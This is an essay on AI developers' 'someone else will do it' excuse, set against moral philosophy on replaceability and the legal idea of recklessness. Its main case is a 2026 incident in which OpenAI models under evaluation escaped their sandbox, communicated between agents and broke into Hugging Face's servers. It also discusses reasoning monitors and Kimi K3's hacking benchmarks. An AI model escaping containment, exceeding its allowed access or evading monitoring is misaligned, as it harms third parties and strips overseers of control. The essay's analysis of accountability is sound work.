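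Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post published the same day. It was much harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models appeared before the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this ambiguity weakened its case. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

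Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. RAND had judged that a level of security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic said that it could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

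Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

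In February, Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected others to be careless. The old clause had allowed it to lower its safeguards only when a particular rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic justifies the change by claiming that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, and it may be right. But it also concedes in the policy that the situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen".

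The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July and still current at the start of December, no longer contains the clause about lowering required safeguards. Anthropic now says it will not weaken its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. If it believes the AI industry is imposing a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, it must publish its reasoning, including how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, it must be approved by both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

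The policy also sets out when Anthropic will delay the most capable systems, meaning those that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. A race is most likely in that situation, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

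*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, defends it. The post points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it also accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

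Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some had stopped believing in any laboratory's safety commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise Anthropic could not keep. On that view, the policy change could itself start the kind of race GovAI described, with laboratories dropping their promises before their safeguards.

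### "Not a safe AI company"

The decision came up again in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

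The signatories seldom agree about AI. They include safety researchers such as Krueger, but also Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. In *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 names within a week. This mix shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do instead.

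*'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is accurate. But the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because the company announced the February change and explained it at length.

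Nate Soares, who signed the statement and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is less sure that racing is always wrong. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says that leaders of AI companies excuse themselves by claiming that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether that is moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on such a task must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic's policy imposes a weaker version of this duty by requiring the company to report its efforts to encourage regulation whenever it relies on its competitors' conduct.

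Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, but it is another comparison with competitors, and the best safeguards in a careless industry may still be inadequate.

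Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic's chief executive argued, without relying on such comparisons, that the risks of AI are not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that where many companies can build powerful systems, how each of them does it "matters enormously". Whether someone can misuse a model to build a weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, he says, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it. If he is right, no large developer can say that its own carelessness makes little difference.

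*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used the essay to announce that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company was therefore willing to hold back without waiting for every competitor to do the same. But it had made no binding promise to do so, and it can end the pause whenever it chooses.

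## "If I don't, someone else will" as a moral argument

Amodei thinks each large developer's behavior matters enormously. Suppose he is wrong about one company, and the total harm is the same as it would have been without its careless release. The inevitability argument still excuses that company only if its third premise is true, that conduct which changes the total harm little deserves little blame. Philosophers have debated this premise since the 1970s, using examples about weapons research, murder and stolen lunches, and some accept something close to it.

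### Weapons research and stolen beans

A scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, points out that the same argument would permit working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. Most people refuse to take the argument seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

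Glover separates this argument from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes a contribution only looks small because the problem is so big. Saving one person from starving hardly changes world hunger, but it matters enormously to that person. In other cases the effect really is tiny for everyone it touches, and Glover illustrates these with a story about bandits.

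A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's plate of beans. A week later they want to do it again, but they now have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice losing one. This time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, and the bandits leave satisfied that none of them has done anyone noticeable harm.

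Glover answers the bandits' argument with what he calls the principle of divisibility. If harm comes in degrees, and a hundred acts together do a noticeable amount of it, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm rather than zero. Each bandit eats a hundred beans in both raids, so each does as much harm both times as taking one whole lunch.

This doesn't help with the weapons scientist, because he may do a great deal of work on the weapons, and his replacement would do the same work. Glover rejects the test of asking "what if everyone did that?" because a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If every scientist in exactly that position accepted, the weapons programme would be no bigger than if they had all refused.

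Glover gives more weight to side effects. A scientist who turns the job down may do useful research elsewhere that the other applicants might not have done. If he says publicly that he refused on principle, such work may become a little less respectable among his colleagues. Side effects can also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls this a spiral and thinks people often underestimate it. But he concedes that side effects won't always decide the question. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no net harm by taking the job, and Glover's view then gives no reason to call it wrong.

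He also warns against confusing judgements of acts with judgements of people. We may admire someone who refuses to take part in evil whatever the cost, and still think the refusal was a mistake. The same distinction counts against the third premise, which is about blame. Someone who takes the weapons job without caring whom the weapons kill may make no difference to the number of deaths, but his indifference is still a fault in him.

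### George and the keener chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes a case in which turning down a job would let someone worse take it. George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague admits that this is partly why he wants George to take the job.

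A utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, would say that George should obviously take the job. Bernard Williams thinks this answer is wrong because it leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments on which he has built his life. Williams finds it absurd to demand that he put it aside because another man's ambitions have changed which choice produces the most happiness.

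Williams's other example is harder. A traveller named Jim arrives in a small town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should kill the one, but he doesn't accept that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, and he says the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

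Glover replies that people can care too much about keeping their own hands clean. He retells a story from Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Jim would behave rather like her if he let nineteen more people die to preserve his integrity.

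The two philosophers disagree about whether a decent person may refuse to take part, but neither of their arguments justifies taking part and doing it badly. Williams's objection supports George only if he refuses, and the utilitarian case for his taking part depends on his being less dangerous than the other chemist.

### Two gunmen and a thousand torturers

In George's case only one chemist gets the job. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considers a case in which everyone goes ahead. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and he would have died even if one of them had held his fire. The death is overdetermined, so if we look at each shot by itself, neither made anything worse, and we seem forced to conclude that neither gunman did wrong.

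Parfit calls this conclusion absurd. He argues that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y act wrongly because together they kill the man. Parfit thinks people should accept this whatever moral theory they hold. Tort law has had to develop its own way of handling harms that have two sufficient causes.

Parfit limits the set to the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, the set could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the man's death, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

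The same reasoning covers acts whose individual harm nobody could notice. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim, and each turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much, although no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer is acting just as wrongly as before.

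Parfit could say, as Glover does of the bandits, that each torturer adds a tiny amount to a thousand people's pain, and that these amounts add up. He is inclined to believe this, but some people deny that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. So he prefers to base his argument on what the torturers do together, which both sides can accept.

### A backup that never acts

People who want to avoid blame often say they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) interprets such excuses as appeals to the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argues that this principle is false.

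In Frankfurt's main example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal himself. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make him do it by a threat, hypnosis or some interference with his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what happened.

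Some philosophers reply that Jones did have a small alternative. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, they argue that Black's plan relies on some early sign of what Jones will decide, and that Jones could have given a different sign. The weapons scientist cannot make much use of this reply, because he had the far larger alternative of turning the job down. Although the research was inevitable, his part in it was not, so he has a weaker excuse than Jones.

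The scientist might answer that he is responsible for taking the job but not for the weapons, since they would have existed anyway. Frankfurt wrote about responsibility for actions, and his example does not prove that people are responsible for outcomes they couldn't have prevented. But his reasoning extends naturally to outcomes. If the rival chemist never did any of the research, his willingness to do it does not help explain how the weapons came to exist.

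Frankfurt does think a person is not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. He describes a man who panics at a terrible threat, forgets everything else, and does what is demanded. He contrasts him with a man who had already decided to do the same thing when he received the threat, and who acts on that original decision. The threat excuses the first man but not the second, even if the second cites it afterwards.

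### Kagan, Nefsky and Kutz on making a difference

These examples cast doubt on the third premise, but its defenders can ask why anyone should hold back if doing so changes nothing. Shelly Kagan (2011) answers in *Do I Make a Difference?* that many acts that seem to change nothing have a small chance of changing a great deal.

He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. The first 24 purchases from each crate have no effect on the next order, and the 25th causes a farm to raise and kill another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one death on average, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for each chicken he sold. In general, if *n* people act, and one unknown act among them triggers a harm of size *B*, each person's expected contribution is *B*/*n*.

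Kagan argues that someone who judges acts by their expected consequences should condemn the purchase if the birds' suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating them. This includes purchases by the 24 customers who turn out to have made no difference. An act can therefore deserve criticism for risking harm, even if it caused none.

The calculation needs some act to trigger the harm. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses a case adapted from Parfit in which no act seems able to. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand other people each have a pint of water. Whatever they pour into a cart will be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little to change how thirsty anyone feels.

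Nikhil Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) summarises the dispute. Kagan and his allies argue that some drop must make a difference, because if no extra drop ever did, ten thousand drops could not make one either, which is plainly false. This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing all of them does. Nefsky replies that nobody has solved this paradox, so Kagan cannot use it to prove that a sharp threshold exists.

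Nefsky herself thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it doesn't make the difference by itself. Pouring in a pint, for example, can be real progress towards relieving the men's thirst. So she denies that a reason to act requires a chance of making the difference. But she insists that the act must be able to help in some way, because otherwise there would be no point in doing it.

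Christopher Kutz, whose account she criticises, requires less for complicity. He argues that people take part in what a group does if they act with a "participatory intention", meaning that they intend to do their part in a joint project. Each of them can then truthfully say "we did it" and shares in the authorship of the outcome, however little difference their own act made.

Nefsky objects that someone who thinks their pint of water is useless has no reason to think that pouring it in is doing their part. Kutz could answer that pouring it in expresses solidarity, but waving a supportive banner would do that just as well and leave the men thirsty. This is a strong objection to using participation as a reason to help. It is a weaker objection to Kutz's account of blame, because Nefsky is asking how people can prevent future harm. After a robbery, we can blame the lookout for joining in without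 showing that he was useful.

Venkatesh argues that this debate about tiny contributions does not resolve George's problem. If the other chemist is certain to take the job and do equivalent work, George has no chance of triggering anything by accepting. The expected difference he makes is zero, even though the job matters a great deal. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and thinks it is common in market economies. For example, a clothing manufacturer that improves its workers' conditions may lose its orders to a competitor that treats its workers worse.

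However, a release adds no expected harm only if someone else is certain to publish an equivalent model. Suppose a release will injure 1,000 people, and there is a 95 per cent chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model if the company doesn't. By publishing, the company adds 5 per cent of 1,000, or 50 expected injuries. Parfit warns against treating small chances as zero when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer who ignored a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people would be ignoring one expected death, and a reactor has many components, each of which could fail on any day.

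### The best case for replaceability

Replaceability means that someone else would do the same thing if a given person did not. In some cases we clearly should take it into account. Parfit describes a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform. Five rescuers are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If he stays, he can claim a fifth share in saving a hundred lives, but the ten people die. He should go, because the other four will save the miners without him.

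The same reasoning can permit acts that would normally be terrible. In another of Parfit's examples, X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a second person's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because it saves somebody else and leaves the victim no worse off. He considers X the real murderer.

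*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, defends the consequentialist answer in more general terms. It argues that if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever one person does, that person's cooperation would be a pointless gesture, and the fault lies with "the bad actors, not with our moral theory".

A developer can make a fairly strong argument with this reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is about to publish a dangerous model with no testing or safeguards, and that criminals will use it to injure 1,000 people. If a more careful company publishes first, the rival won't publish its model. The careful company has removed the most dangerous material from its training data and warned the people who need to prepare, so misuse of its model will injure 400.

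| What the company does | What the rival does | People injured |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Publishes carelessly | 1,000 |
| Publishes carefully | Drops its plans | 400 |
| Publishes carelessly | Drops its plans | 1,000 |

By publishing carefully, the company spares 600 people, so someone who cares only about consequences should be glad that it published. Williams might still object if someone demanded that the company publish against its founders' deepest convictions, but that objection doesn't apply to a company that wants to publish.

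The same table does not support a careless company's use of this argument. Its release was no worse than staying out, but it could also have published carefully, and compared with that option its carelessness injured 600 people. The rival would have replaced the company only if the company had withdrawn, so no one else would have been careless in its place if it had published carefully.

George's case has the same structure. His taking the job does some good because he would advance the research more slowly than the keener chemist. If he works with equal zeal, the only benefit left is his salary. Glover imagines a scientist who takes such a job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, and warns that constant deceit may spread into the rest of his life. A developer that enters a race to restrain it faces a similar danger, since its staff will spend their days trying to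 win.

The table assumes that the careful company can publish first, but proper testing takes time. If it takes two months and the rival will publish in one, the careful company will release its model after the rival's. Criminals can use the rival's model, so the careful company's precautions protect hardly anyone. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences may then have little objection to skipping the tests, provided the rival is certain to publish and there are no side effects.

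This is the strongest excuse for carelessness based on replaceability, and it is very narrow. Even here, instead of rushing, the company would do better to let the rival go first, finish its own tests, and tell defenders what such models can do.

Companies may also apply the argument where it doesn't hold. Glover discusses the worry that if they reasoned this way, most people would do so in their own favour and cause a disaster. He replies partly that a consequentialist can consistently follow such a doctrine in secret. A company can't do that once it publishes the argument in a policy, and its competitors can read the policy too.

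### Two developers with the same dangerous model

In a hypothetical case, two companies, Alder and Birch, have separately trained the same dangerous model, and neither has tested it properly. Once either company publishes the weights, criminals will use them to injure 1,000 people. If the other company then publishes its copy too, nobody else will be injured.

Suppose first that both companies publish on Monday morning, and criminals use a published model to injure 1,000 people. If we count only what each release changed, Alder injured nobody, because criminals would have done the same damage with Birch's copy. The same is true of Birch, so by this count neither company made anything worse. On Parfit's view, both acted wrongly, because together they are the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. He also rejects dividing an outcome into shares, so neither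 company can claim to be responsible for only 500 injuries.

The blog's defence of consequentialism doesn't excuse the companies either. Under that defence, the fault lies with the bad actors determined to cause the harm, and a blameless person may stop resisting them. Here each company would have to call the other the bad actor while doing the same thing itself.

Glover would ask about side effects, such as whether two careless releases in one day make the next company less likely to test its model. If there were none, he would have to accept that neither release made the outcome worse, though he could still think badly of the executives who approved them. Kagan's reasoning depends on what each company could have known beforehand. If Alder put the chance that Birch would publish at 90 per cent, the expected harm from its own release was 100 injuries, and consequentialists can condemn Alder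 for taking that risk even though its release turned out to add no injuries.

Kutz's account doesn't make the two companies accountable for each other's releases, because competitors aren't normally doing their parts in a joint project. It applies more naturally inside each company. An engineer at Alder who helped prepare the release, intending to do her part, can't escape blame by saying that a colleague would have done it if she had refused. Nefsky's account concerns reasons to act, so it offers little guidance on blame after the fact. It suggests that Alder had a reason to hold back if doing so could have helped prevent the harm, perhaps by encouraging Birch to wait as well.

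Now suppose Alder publishes on Monday, and Birch, which was going to publish on Tuesday, cancels when it hears the news. This is closer to what people mean when they say that someone else would have done it, and Parfit's claim about sets becomes harder to apply. Birch published nothing, so there is no second release to put in the set. If Alder alone had acted differently, Birch would have gone ahead and criminals would have injured the same people a day later. Parfit could treat Birch's readiness to publish as part of its conduct, but then Birch would share the blame for harm done with a model it never released.

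Frankfurt and Williams give clearer answers here. If Alder decided to publish before considering Birch, Birch is like Black, who waits in the background and does nothing. Alder is as responsible for its release as if Birch had never existed. Williams would add that Alder is specially responsible for its own actions, not for what Birch intends to do. Neither philosopher says how severely to blame Alder, but neither treats Birch's plans as a reason to blame it less.

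Alder might say that it published because it was afraid of Birch. Frankfurt's point about idle backups would then not apply directly, since the fear helps to explain the decision. But the excuse he allows is for people who acted only because they could not do otherwise. Many people would sympathise with Alder's fear of losing a race, but Alder could still have kept the weights on its own computers.

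Only the view that judges each act solely by its consequences comes close to excusing Alder. Even then, Alder has to be right that Birch would have published the same model, just as carelessly and at almost the same time. Alder could not know that the two models were equally dangerous, because it skipped its tests.

Parfit adds that even an agent that has done the best it could on its own should also have asked whether it belonged to a group that could have done better together, and whether it could have persuaded the others. Alder and Birch are such a group, because 1,000 people would have escaped injury if both had kept their weights private. If Birch would have agreed to that, Alder should have proposed it before Monday.

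## Recklessness: what makes a developer's conduct blameworthy

Alder, the invented company that published an untested model, was careless. Critics of real AI companies often call them reckless, which is a more serious charge because it means that a company knew about a danger and went ahead anyway. Evidence for it has to come from what the company had learned from its tests and staff, and from the precautions it took or skipped.

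### The elements of recklessness

Many American states have borrowed their definition of recklessness from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The definition is also a useful guide to moral blame. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of causing some harm. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and the circumstances known to him.

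A developer can be aware of a risk without knowing exactly what will go wrong. If its tests show that a model can break into weakly defended networks, the developer knows that somebody may use the model to attack a clinic, even if it can't say which clinic.

A risk does not become substantial at any fixed percentage, and the reason for taking it matters as much as its size. A surgeon may be right to perform an operation that kills one patient in three if all of them would die without it. Someone who drops bricks off a roof for fun has no justification, even if the chance of hitting anyone is 1 per cent.

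The developer also has to justify the particular risk it took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that injures 50,000 people, or 50 expected injuries. Two more weeks of testing and repairs would halve that chance. The model's benefits may justify publishing it, but to justify skipping the extra testing and repairs, the developer has to show that having those benefits two weeks sooner is worth 25 additional expected injuries.

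A developer disregards a risk by knowing about it and going ahead anyway. Precautions count in the developer's favour because they make the risk smaller and easier to justify, but a precaution the developer knows to be useless does neither. The requirement of a gross deviation excludes ordinary lapses, such as a tester misreading one result among hundreds.

These elements separate recklessness from three other things that can look like it after a disaster:

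| | Did the developer know of a substantial risk? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Yes, and it had no good reason to take it | Tests show that the model can attack hospital networks, and the company publishes on schedule to beat a rival |
| Negligence | No, but it should have | The company never thought to run the tests |
| Reasonable risk-taking | Yes, and it had a good reason to take it | The company reduces the risk as far as it sensibly can, and publishes because defenders badly need the model |
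| Bad luck | No, and careful testing would not have revealed it | A year later, somebody invents a technique that makes the model dangerous |

A company that avoids testing its model for dangerous capabilities can still be reckless, not just negligent. Suppose the model's general performance matches that of closed models that can break into networks, and the company skips the hacking tests because it would rather not know the results. The company is already aware of a substantial risk that the model is dangerous, and it disregards that risk by publishing the model.

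If other companies' open-weight models are already available and equally dangerous, a release may add too little risk to count as substantial. It may also be easier to justify if waiting would protect nobody. But the Code judges people on the circumstances known to them, so a comparison made afterwards is little help to a developer that never compared its model with others. The absence of harm is little help either, because the Code makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if no one is harmed.

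### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its commercial products have, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, the hosting site for open-weight models, while looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model at the time, also took part.

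Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another AI hosting company, and into a user's account at a third service. They could read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials, within OpenAI's own network.

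The attack could have done far more damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. In a later update, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the attack as the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has identified from its models.

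Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that it was involved and disclosed this the next day. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had contained the attack, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). Executives at other companies wanted to know more, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August.

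### What OpenAI's staff knew

The technical report and the blog post that accompanied it revealed that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an AI agent exchanging messages with others through a shared system, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The runs continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the messages to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
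| 5 July | Heavy activity by the agents had knocked out an internal service | Staff closed one route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw its models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI gives a more guarded account, saying that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message system or realise how significant the communication between agents was.

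Both accounts could be accurate, because one team in a company may not know what another knows. If the on-call staff in June understood that the agents had got past their restrictions, they knew of a risk. If the leaders who restarted the evaluations in July had never heard about the events of May or June, they knew less, and the main fault may have been negligence in passing on warnings. That could become recklessness if managers knew that warnings tended to get lost and did nothing about it.

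Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report includes none of the employees' reasoning. That reasoning would be the best evidence of whether anyone consciously disregarded the risk. OpenAI is also inconsistent about admitting fault. In a passage from the technical report quoted by Axios, the company writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas in the blog post it admits fault by writing that they "should have".

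The evaluations also lacked precautions that OpenAI was already using elsewhere. OpenAI monitored many training runs with software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm when the reasoning looks dangerous, but it did not use this software on these evaluations. It found afterwards that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It also found that giving a model the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make it over a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around it.

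### The charge of recklessness

Within days of the disclosure, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI is "just being completely reckless with these models". He says this because the company reduces their safeguards, runs them in badly isolated environments and doesn't watch them closely enough to intervene. He also thinks it treated the incident as marketing.

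OpenAI's account a month later confirmed much of this, including that the safeguards were reduced and the monitoring software was not running. The company has more of a defence on isolation, because it had tested the environment and the models got out by combining previously unknown flaws. If that were the whole story, the escape would look much like bad luck.

Horatau, a security engineer, disagrees in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). He points out that the agents could all reach a shared component with network access, which he considers a basic design mistake. Engineers have had trouble with such environments for over 30 years, so they now assume that any barrier will eventually fail, and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. On this view, OpenAI could not have predicted the particular flaws, but it should have expected some, especially since it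 was testing models on their ability to find flaws.

The evaluations had a good purpose, since a company that never tests for dangerous abilities does not know what it is about to release. That purpose justifies reducing safeguards somewhat, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the company had no such reason to leave monitoring off, since monitoring would have raised the alarm without preventing the models from attempting the test.

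The published evidence supports a finding of negligence. The case for recklessness rests mainly on the decisions to continue after the alert of 27 June and to restart in July, when staff had already seen the agents go where they shouldn't. The precautions staff took before restarting count against recklessness, although the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The crucial question is whether staff knew those precautions were inadequate, and investigators may yet answer it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

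Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected in Straight Arrow to saying that the AI had gone "rogue", because it suggests that the model is to blame instead of the company. The models did take steps nobody had told them to take. But the charge of recklessness concerns the decisions of people at OpenAI, who chose the safeguards, designed the environment and carried on after the warnings.

OpenAI's remedies make a second incident harder to excuse. It quarantined the research model's weights and now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. At the end of August, the company's largest planned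 training run was still on hold. If staff ignored a similar alert now, OpenAI could hardly claim that nobody had understood what it meant.

### Whether open-weight models change the verdict on OpenAI

OpenAI says that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the incident. A defender of the company might argue that its carelessness therefore matters little, since someone would soon have done the same with a downloaded model.

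That argument doesn't reduce the risk OpenAI took. The danger to Hugging Face in July came from an evaluation on OpenAI's own computers, and no one else was about to run the same evaluation. If another company's model had broken into Hugging Face in October, that would have been a second attack.

Defenders need to know what models with hacking abilities can do, so the spread of these abilities could help to justify the evaluation, but it doesn't help to justify running the evaluation unmonitored. If anything, a company that expects these abilities to spread has shown that it understands how dangerous they are.

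Under the Code, whether OpenAI's conduct was a gross deviation depends on how a law-abiding person would have acted, and that standard does not change because several companies made the same mistake. OpenAI's failure may have been fairly typical of the industry, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

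Hugging Face used an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack afterwards because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers. It ran the model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and the attack data and stolen credentials never left its systems. Hugging Face says that this is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, but recommends that defenders have a capable model of their own ready in advance. The episode counts in favour of Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.2, but has no bearing on what OpenAI knew or did.

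### Kimi K3 and a fixed release date

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker runs code of their choice on the target. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

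In the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had also used on GLM-5.2, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and four closed models had finished it in earlier tests. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. They added that their simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

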